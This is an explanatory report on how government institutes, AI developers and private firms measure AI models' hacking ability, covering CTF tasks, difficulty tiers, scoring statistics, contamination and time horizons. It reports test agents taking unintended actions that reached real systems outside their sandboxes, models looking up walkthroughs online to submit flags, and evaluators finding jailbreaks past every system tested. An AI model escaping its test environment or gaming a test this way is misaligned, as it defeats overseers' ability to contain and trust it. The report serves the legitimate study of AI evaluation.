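# How governments and AI developers test models for cyber risk, and how far the results can be compared

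## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and what a test consists of

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can attack computer systems. These models are large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to continue or answer the text they receive. Such a model can only write text on its own, but it can operate a computer when connected to a second program that carries out the commands it writes. It is then called an agent. An agent that can find a network's weak points is as useful to an intruder as to the network's owner. Governments and the companies that train models therefore want to know, preferably before release, how much of an attack a model can carry out by itself.

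The tests range from short hacking puzzles to simulated company networks that would occupy an expert for many hours. Two government bodies, one British and one American, run many of them, as do the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot. A few private firms also test models, usually under contract to a developer.

### The testers and their access to models

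The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. The press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) describes its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. AISI grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in February 2025. A statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), gave priority to its work on national security and crime. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister divided up that department's functions and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

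The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". It publishes papers, blog posts and a recurring *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose first edition pooled two years of results.

All of that access is voluntary. AISI is not a regulator, and no British statute gives it a right to see a model. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee pointed out on 18 November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The Labour Party promised binding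 rules for the largest developers in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced them as of October 2026, according to Rough notes. Ministers had also not used the narrower powers to regulate AI safety that they gained under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that month that the government would legislate "wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The legal changes that the government described on the same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), concerned the protection of essential services and the reporting of incidents and near misses, but not access to models.

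AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its public cyber results date from its time as CAISI. Its access to models also depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing before and after public release, Executive Gov reported. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A bill to establish the centre in law passed the House science committee in June, Roll Call reported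 in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Much of the American work has since moved out of public view. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but the order does not require developers to submit models or obtain a licence. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August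 but did not release it. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Comparisons of British and American results must therefore rely largely on older American ones.

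Developers have the fullest access. A developer can test every checkpoint (a saved version of a model from some point in its training), with or without protections, using as much computing power as it likes. It tests mainly under its own safety policy, in which a high enough result may cross a capability threshold and trigger stronger protections. It publishes some of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the paper that set out AISI's purpose, the British government argued for public testing on the grounds that such in-house research had "no common standard in quality or consistency" and that some questions of national security require very sensitive knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that no private company can match the federal government's access to classified intelligence.

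The best-known private evaluator is Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs. It builds hacking tasks and runs them on unreleased models under contract with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of its findings reach the public through its clients' system cards, so the clients have a large say in what appears. Other firms supply tests to governments. Scale AI has a joint research agreement with CAISI, though its first product, according to FedScoop, covers chemistry, not hacking. Scale keeps the questions secret, which prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, gave the usual reason for secrecy, which is that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests and score well because they have seen the material before.

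### Capability, safeguards and propensity

News reports often mix up three questions about a model: what it can do, whether its safeguards work, and what it does without being asked.

Capability is the most a model can achieve on a task when testers try to get its best performance. Testers call that effort elicitation. It covers the wording of instructions, the choice of tools and the number of attempts, and poor elicitation makes a strong model look weak. The result of a test is typically a success rate. AISI's trends report, for example, gives success rates on apprentice-level cyber tasks of under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025.

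Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with an attack. They include model-level safeguards, where the developer trains the model to refuse, and system-level ones, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff and software that watch accounts for misuse. To test safeguards, an evaluator poses as a malicious user. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts do this in May 2026, as described in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). The experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and when it declined they turned to a custom algorithm. Evaluators measure safeguards by how much effort it takes to get past them. AISI's trends report gives the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two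 generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although AISI still found a way past the protections of every system it tested.

Propensity is a model's tendency to do things that its instructions did not call for. In December 2025 the British government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself took actions their operators had not intended, including reaching real systems outside the test. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that in each case the operators set a task, usually with some rules or details of the environment, and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction.

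An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. A developer may reasonably release a model that is very good at hacking if its safeguards are sound, and weak safeguards matter little if the model is bad at hacking. A model that breaks into a server because a tester told it to has demonstrated capability, but not an inclination to break into servers.

### Why capability tests run without the safeguards

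Testers usually measure capability with system-level safeguards switched off and, where possible, use a version of the model that rarely refuses. Executive Gov reported that developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

One reason to test a model without safeguards is to measure its skill accurately. If a filter blocks the tester's third command, the model scores zero, just as it would if it lacked the skill to do the task. A change to the filter between two releases would then look like a change in skill. The other reason is that safeguards can fail while the model's capability stays the same. Users find jailbreaks, and thieves may steal a model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. A test without safeguards comes closer to measuring the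 help an attacker would get if every protection failed.

A developer can easily turn off system-level filters for one tester's account. Refusals are harder to remove because they are trained into the model, so the developer must either train a separate version or leave the tester to find wording that the ordinary version will not refuse. If the model still refuses some tasks, the score reflects those refusals as well as its hacking ability.

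Under this practice, the tested model differs from the one customers use. A capability score therefore overstates what an ordinary customer can get the released model to do, and it is also a poor guide to what the model is inclined to do. Narayan observed that the incidents of 2026 all arose in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced.

### One run from start to finish

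A run is one attempt by one model at one task. The example here, a small web shop with a flaw in its login page, is invented but follows a common pattern.

The tester first builds the target by installing the shop on a virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software) and hiding a string of random characters in its database. The string is called the flag, and a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained puzzle in which the player must retrieve one. Security professionals competed at such puzzles long before language models existed. The model uses a second virtual machine, which has the usual hacking programs on it. Both machines sit in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the attack away from real computers. Sandboxes differ in how strictly they limit outside access. AISI had deliberately left internet access on in the test that led to its own incident in 2026, and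 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was tightening those limits and adding real-time monitoring.

The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, feeds back results and keeps it working. It sends the model an opening prompt with the goal, the target's address, the format of the flag and any rules. It also lists the available tools, typically a command line, a way to run short programs and a way to submit an answer.

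The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as a scan to see which services the target offers. The scaffold runs the command on the second machine, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back. The model reads it and writes the next command. After a few rounds, the model finds the login page. It types a stray quotation mark into the name field, and the shop returns a database error, a sign that the shop puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The model then writes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something it should not. Here it is a line of text that makes the database print its contents, including the flag, which the model submits.

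The designer of this task planted the flaw and knows where it is. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Measuring whether a model can find zero-days in real software requires a different kind of test.

Every run has a limit, usually a token budget. A token is a chunk of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the budget caps how many the model may process before the scaffold stops the run. Budgets look enormous because the model rereads the transcript at every turn. If each turn adds *a* tokens, then *n* turns require the model to process

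*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in all. With 1,000 new tokens per turn, 100 turns come to about 5 million, though the transcript itself is only 100,000 tokens long. A tester who counts all processing and a tester who counts only new text would give figures 50 times apart for the same run. Scaffolds can slow this growth by replacing old parts of the transcript with a summary, at the risk of losing a detail that matters later.

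The run ends when the model submits the right flag, gives up or uses up its budget. A program then compares the submitted string with the hidden one and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise, with no partial credit. The main appeal of CTF tasks is that this scoring requires no human judgement. But a model can score 0 because it lacked skill, refused the task, had too small a budget or was attacking a machine that crashed, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

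Because a model's output contains an element of chance, testers repeat the run. Suppose the model finds the flag in 2 runs out of 10. Its success rate is 20%. Some testers report a different quantity, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, known as pass@*k*. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and for *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10 this gives about 89%. Both numbers are honest descriptions of the same model on the same task. The success rate suits a question about reliability, and pass@*k* suits an attacker who can afford to fail nine times.

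### From chat questions to simulated networks

When AISI first tested models in 2023, its testers mostly asked them questions in a chat window and judged the answers. In a September 2024 post, AISI described months of experience with a faster, automated version, in which a program asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the replies. These tests are quick and cheap to run, but they measure only knowledge. A model may correctly explain how an attack on a login page works and still fail to carry one out because it mistypes a command or can't interpret an unexpected error.

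Tests that require models to act, not just answer questions, came into use in 2024. That April, AISI publicly released Inspect, its evaluation software, which supports tool use and multi-turn exchanges as well as simple questions. In May, it published its first technical results, covering cyber and agent abilities, chemistry, biology and safeguards. Its cyber tests came to use mainly CTF tasks, which AISI sorted into tiers of difficulty.

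A CTF task tests one or a few skills on a target small enough to build in large numbers. A real intrusion is longer. The attacker gets into one machine, finds a password there, uses it to reach a second machine, and may discover hours later that an early choice has blocked the attack. To test models on longer attacks, AISI added cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack through many linked steps. Testers can record how many steps the model completed as well as whether it reached the end, so even a failed run is informative.

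## Short hacking tasks graded by difficulty

AISI's longest record of models' progress at hacking comes from a collection of CTF tasks that it calls its narrow cyber suite. The results cover models released since November 2022. AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the skills tested as vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and cryptography.

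Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the harder tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In some, the model must write exploits for flaws in how a program handles memory. In others, it must break an encryption scheme or unpack malware whose maker scrambled the code to hide what it does. AISI has released a version of Inspect Cyber, the framework it uses to build and run such tests, but keeps the tasks private.

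### The four tiers

AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by how much experience a person would need to solve them. The table gives the definitions from the July 2026 post, with the number of tasks from each tier in a 70-task subset.

| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little security experience | 18 |
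| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The full suite is still growing. It had 95 tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and 96 by July. AISI uses the subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones, because the average score over a changing set of tasks would shift even if new models were no better or worse than old ones.

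The tier labels have not stayed fixed either. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equated "apprentice" with less than one year of experience. Seven months later, "apprentice" meant roughly one to three years, while "expert" meant ten years or more in both documents. If AISI only rewrote the description, its trend lines are still valid. If it also moved tasks between tiers, apprentice scores from 2025 and 2026 cover different sets of tasks. Using a fixed subset of tasks keeps scores comparable within a single chart, but it doesn't ensure that percentages from different reports are comparable.

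### How runs become a pass rate

A model attempts every task several times. If a tier has *T* tasks, the model makes *n* runs at each, and *s*ᵢ of the runs at task *i* succeed, the pass rate for the tier is the average of the separate task rates:

pass rate = (1/*T*) · Σ *s*ᵢ/*n*

For the two lower tiers, AISI ran each task ten times with older models and has run each five times since OpenAI's GPT-5, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by trying the task again a few times.

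Suppose a model makes five runs at each of eight expert tasks, and the successes are 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0. That is 23 successes in 40 runs, a pass rate of 57.5%. The eight task rates run from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points. If the eight tasks are a sample of all the expert-level tasks that AISI might have written, the standard error of the average is

45/√8 ≈ 16 points

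and a range of two standard errors either side stretches from about 26% to 89%. Another eight tasks of the same general difficulty could easily have made this model look mediocre, or close to perfect.

Most of the spread comes from differences between tasks, not from luck within a task, so increasing the runs at each of the eight tasks from five to 500 would reduce the standard error only from 16 points to 15. With the same spread, a tier of 25 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points. Treating the 40 runs as 40 independent trials understates the standard error at about 8 points, half the proper figure, because five runs at one task mostly repeat the same information.

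If a tester wants to know only how well the model does on these eight tasks, the error is smaller, about 5 points, because it comes only from chance variation between runs. Testers can therefore compare two models on the same tasks more precisely than they can measure either model's general hacking skill. AISI accounts for both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs when it estimates time horizons, which rate models by the length of task they can complete. It resamples the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time.

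The expert tier of the full suite appears to have more than eight tasks. The Decoder gives expert pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Eight tasks with five runs each can produce only multiples of 2.5%, and none of these figures is one. All four match a whole number of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would be the total number of runs for 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more runs than Mythos Preview, a lead The Decoder rightly describes as within the margin of error. The gap of at least 16 points between these two models and the other two is harder to attribute to chance.

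### Results from 2023 to 2026

AISI reported in December 2025 that apprentice pass rates had risen from under 9% to 50%. Nearly all of that rise took place in less than two years, since the best models passed only just over 10% in early 2024. No model completed any expert task before April 2025. The first successes came later that year, and in April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert runs. The Decoder's slightly lower figure for the same model comes from the later comparison with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 reached 99% on practitioner tasks.

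The Decoder reports that the leading models have all had perfect scores on the basic tasks (presumably the two lower tiers) since February 2026 or earlier, so these tasks no longer test them. A rise from 50% on apprentice tasks, for models released up to October 2025, to a perfect score by February is very steep, and the two figures may not have been measured under the same conditions.

Irregular saw a similar jump on its own hard-tier tasks, where the success rate rose from near zero to roughly 60%. The figures come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post the two organisations worked on together. They warned that their samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

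AISI's scoring method and token budgets both affect how the trend looks in its charts. In the Trends Report, the line for each tier tracks the best score so far, so it can only rise or stay level. AISI has tested more than 30 systems across its whole programme, so the best score at any point probably reflects some luck as well as a strong model. In the April 2026 charts, the limit was 2.5 million tokens per run on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper ones. The 73% score on expert tasks was therefore achieved with a limit twenty times higher than on the lower tiers, and the gap between tiers would be wider if all four had the smaller budget.

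### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. A task that every model solves on every run adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help show which model is better. In the 70-task subset, 62 tasks are below the expert tier. If two models solve all 62 every time, but one passes 70% of its runs on the eight expert tasks and the other passes 50%, their averages over the subset are 96.6% and 94.3%. The 20-point gap on the expert tasks becomes a gap of just over 2 points in the averages, and someone who saw only the averages would call the models equal.

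In spring 2026 the expert tier could still measure some further progress, but less than its pass rates suggest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, examined the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every run, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every run once AISI removed the cap. AISI acknowledged that these models were at the limit of what the suite could measure. Both models still failed around three expert runs in ten, but apparently on shorter tasks. Years of experience and hours of work both measure what people find hard, and neither predicts exactly where a model will fail.

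The same thing has happened to tests other than AISI's. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach saturation within months. In late June 2026, Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether models can perform operations such as running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. Axios reported that the security company Wiz and the testing firm Vals AI have been developing similar benchmarks.

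A saturated tier can still separate weaker models from each other. In July 2026, AISI used all four tiers to compare two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. A saturated tier can also help testers notice refusals and faults in the test, since one of these is probably the cause when a leading model suddenly fails apprentice tasks.

### CAISI's 285 public challenges

CAISI built its own test of short tasks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult challenges used in past hacking competitions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as a public benchmark. The challenges came from a training platform at Arizona State University. CAISI calls the platform "pwn.challenge", but the description fits the university's CTF Archive, which runs on a site named pwn.college. Gupta, Gabani and colleagues (2025) explain in *CTF Archive* that they built the archive because competitions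 usually last a day or two and their challenges then disappear. It holds more than 650 challenges from over a decade of contests, and anyone can read the files on the code-sharing site GitHub.

There are no tiers. The score is the percentage of the 285 challenges that a model solves. In July 2026 CAISI reported 70.5% for GPT-5.5, 65.6% for Mythos Preview, 48.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.3% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The standard errors were all 3 points or less. For a single attempt at each of *N* tasks with pass rate *p*, the standard error is

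√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

which for GPT-5.5 gives √(0.705 × 0.295/285), or 2.7 points, exactly the figure CAISI reports. The others match as well, so CAISI probably gave each model one attempt per challenge.

CAISI uses its 285 runs efficiently by attempting 285 different tasks once each. At five runs per task, the same number of runs would cover only 57 tasks, and having a variety of tasks reduces the error most. However, a single attempt cannot distinguish a challenge the model solves every time from one it solved by luck. AISI's repeated runs can, and they also show how much an attacker would gain by trying again.

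GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on both CAISI's and AISI's tests, but neither lead was large enough to rule out chance. GPT-5.5's two scores, 70.5% from CAISI and 71.4% from AISI, are close by coincidence, since the two bodies used different tasks, token budgets and ways of counting tokens.

### Public and private tasks

Anyone can inspect a public task, run it on another model and report a fault in it. This matters because hacking tasks break easily. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found problems such as missing files and inconsistent set-ups in 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, an older public collection. A model that fails a task with a missing file looks weaker than it is. Outsiders cannot check AISI's suite for such faults or judge whether a given task belongs in the expert tier.

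The main risk with public tasks is contamination, meaning that a task or its solution was in the model's training data. Competitors often publish write-ups of how they solved a challenge, and many of these include the flag. A model trained on them may recall the answer, or at least the key trick, without being able to work it out. CAISI seems to be aware of the risk. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it described two of the nine benchmarks as held out and uncontaminated, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was not one of them.

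To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues entered three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges were new and had no published solutions. They also ran the models on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. Each model was tested in two scaffolds, with three attempts per task and a budget of about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the new ones.

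Either contamination or harder competitions would explain that gap. The researchers compared the events using difficulty weights from CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, and found them broadly similar, though they call the weights a coarse measure. In a second experiment, they used one scaffold and told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not use any pre-trained knowledge of the task. The success rate on the old tasks fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that recall had helped. The evidence is weak, since the instruction may also reduce a model's use of legitimate general knowledge, and nobody can check whether the model stopped using what it had memorized.

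The three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks. If that holds more widely, contamination distorts absolute scores more than rankings. However, the study covers only three models, all far weaker than those of 2026. Contamination is also more likely to distort trends over time than rankings. A newer model has usually trained on more recent text, which contains more write-ups, so its score on a fixed set of old challenges could rise even if its skill did not. CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on an archive of old challenges, and nothing published so far shows how much of GPT-5.5's 70.5% score comes from memory.

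Contamination, where a model has seen the answer in training, is a separate problem from a model looking up the answer during the test. CAISI points out that a model can look up an answer even when the task is newer than the model. On Cybench, a public set of 40 competition tasks, CAISI found that models sometimes searched the internet for a walkthrough and submitted the flag they found there. This happened in at least 0.3% of the runs it examined. Testers can prevent such lookups by cutting off internet access, but they have no similar way to remove what a model learned in training.

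Private tasks avoid most of the problem, and they are the better choice for a government body that wants to know what a new model can do. But they can still be exposed, because a tester who runs a closed model through its developer's servers sends the tasks there too, and over many rounds of testing the developer's machines will have handled much of the suite. Open-weight models don't carry this risk when the tester hosts them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's suite also depends partly on Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's results and the developers' may not be fully independent, even though they are published separately.

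Live competitions offer new tasks that outsiders can inspect afterwards, but a task is no longer new once it has been used. Next year's model will face different tasks of unknown relative difficulty, which makes it hard to identify a trend. The contests' time limits also kept Lee and colleagues from repeating their runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins.

### Skills tested in isolation

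Even a perfect score on private, well-built tasks would leave much of an attack untested. AISI says that expert-level CTF tasks "only test specific skills in isolation". A model doing a CTF task also gets help that an intruder would not. It is told which system to attack, and it can infer from the existence of a flag that there is a way in. By contrast, Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, has no deliberately planted route to compromise, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. To address the limits of short tasks, Irregular keeps three separate suites, for bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research on real targets, according to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

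The July 2026 results suggest that a model can do well on short tasks without doing equally well on long attacks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but on a simulated company network with 32 steps, it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

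## Time horizons and the effect of the token budget

A pass rate depends on how difficult the tasks are, so 70% on a hard test may take more skill than 90% on an easy one. A time horizon makes the same results easier to picture by expressing them as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method in March 2025 for software engineering. AISI applies it to the short hacking tasks in its narrow cyber suite.

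### From human times to one number

The method needs a human time for every task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. A model then attempts each task several times, with at most 2.5 million tokens per run, and AISI fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

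P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* · log₂(*h*₅₀/*t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, measured as the time a human needs to complete it, and P(*t*) is the model's chance of solving it. The 50% horizon, *h*₅₀, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the slope *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls with each doubling of length. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h*₅₀ and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, the step from 5 to 10 minutes counts the same as the step from 5 to 10 hours.

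To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so *β* · log₂(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Rearranged, this gives

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ / 2^(1.39/*β*)

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7 would have an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is 1.39/0.7, or about two, doublings shorter. It would solve about 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. One tester could truthfully report a horizon of an hour and another a horizon of 15 minutes, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate. AISI mostly reports the 80% figure.

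Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This is how long an expert would need, not how long the model worked, and it applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite. AISI calls horizons inexact predictors because models fail some tasks that people finish quickly and solve others that people find hard. It still prefers human times to other measures of difficulty because they are more objective.

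### Doubling times

AISI estimates the doubling time with a second fit. It takes the most capable model at each date, plots these models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and fits a straight line. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated 4.7 months at 80% reliability, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9.

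Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, which would have grown to about 45 minutes by April at the February rate. A later AISI analysis put the leading models at roughly two hours with the same token budget. That is more than six months ahead of the trend, although the two analyses may not have fitted their curves in the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported a similar result using an index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

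AISI ran its cyber tests on two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better. A model's position on a chart of such results can therefore change without a new release.

Other researchers have applied METR's method to hacking. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that combined five benchmarks and gave each model one attempt per task. It found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens.

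| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking, five benchmarks | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking, narrow cyber suite | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, narrow cyber suite | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| METR data, analysed by AISI | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

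The starting date affects these figures. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019, because the older models improved more slowly. Apart from AISI's first estimate, the figures in the table all lie between four and six months, which is fairly close agreement for studies with different tasks. But the studies are not fully independent, because all use METR's method and many test the same models. A flaw in using human time to measure difficulty would affect them all.

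Lyptus's three hours and AISI's much shorter horizons may also be closer than they look, because a 50% horizon of three hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes on a curve with the slope of 0.7 used above.

### Too few long tasks

Only six tasks in AISI's suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. AISI has few measured human times for those six. The estimated horizon could have been noticeably shorter if the suite had included different long tasks that models complete less often.

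A logistic fit also needs failures, because it places a model's horizon where its success rate begins to drop. If a model solves every long task, the data don't show where that drop occurs. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks, so its results are nearly as consistent with a horizon of days as with one of many hours. AISI's error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore extend far upwards. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the vertical axis of AISI's chart runs to four days, which is eight times the length of the longest task.

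Consistent errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If experts needed twice as long as AISI assumes on every task, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay at 4.7 months. The trend would change if the error grew with task length. For example, if the true time were proportional to the assumed time raised to the power 1.2, AISI would be underestimating long tasks more than short ones. Each measured doubling would then be 1.2 real doublings, and the doubling time would fall to 3.9 months. Experts probably find a ten-hour task harder to estimate than a ten-minute one, and AISI has the fewest measurements for checking estimates of ten-hour tasks.

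The number of models is also small. To test how much this matters, AISI recalculated the trend before Mythos Preview, leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result does not depend on any single model.

### Raising the token budget

All of AISI's doubling times since February depend on the limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. For most of these tests' history, such limits had little effect on the results. Older models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so a longer run mostly cost more money.

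That began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular each tested models from that month and earlier ones on part of their private task collections, with far larger limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models kept solving more tasks as the limit rose, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

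In these runs, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. An attacker with money can therefore raise the success rate by buying more tokens, which takes no extra skill. Testing at higher budgets is harder to fund because each further doubling costs twice as much as the one before.

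*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic study of the effect at AISI. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the power used to train it. The researchers tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold and had ten runs at each task, five with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was correct and five without.

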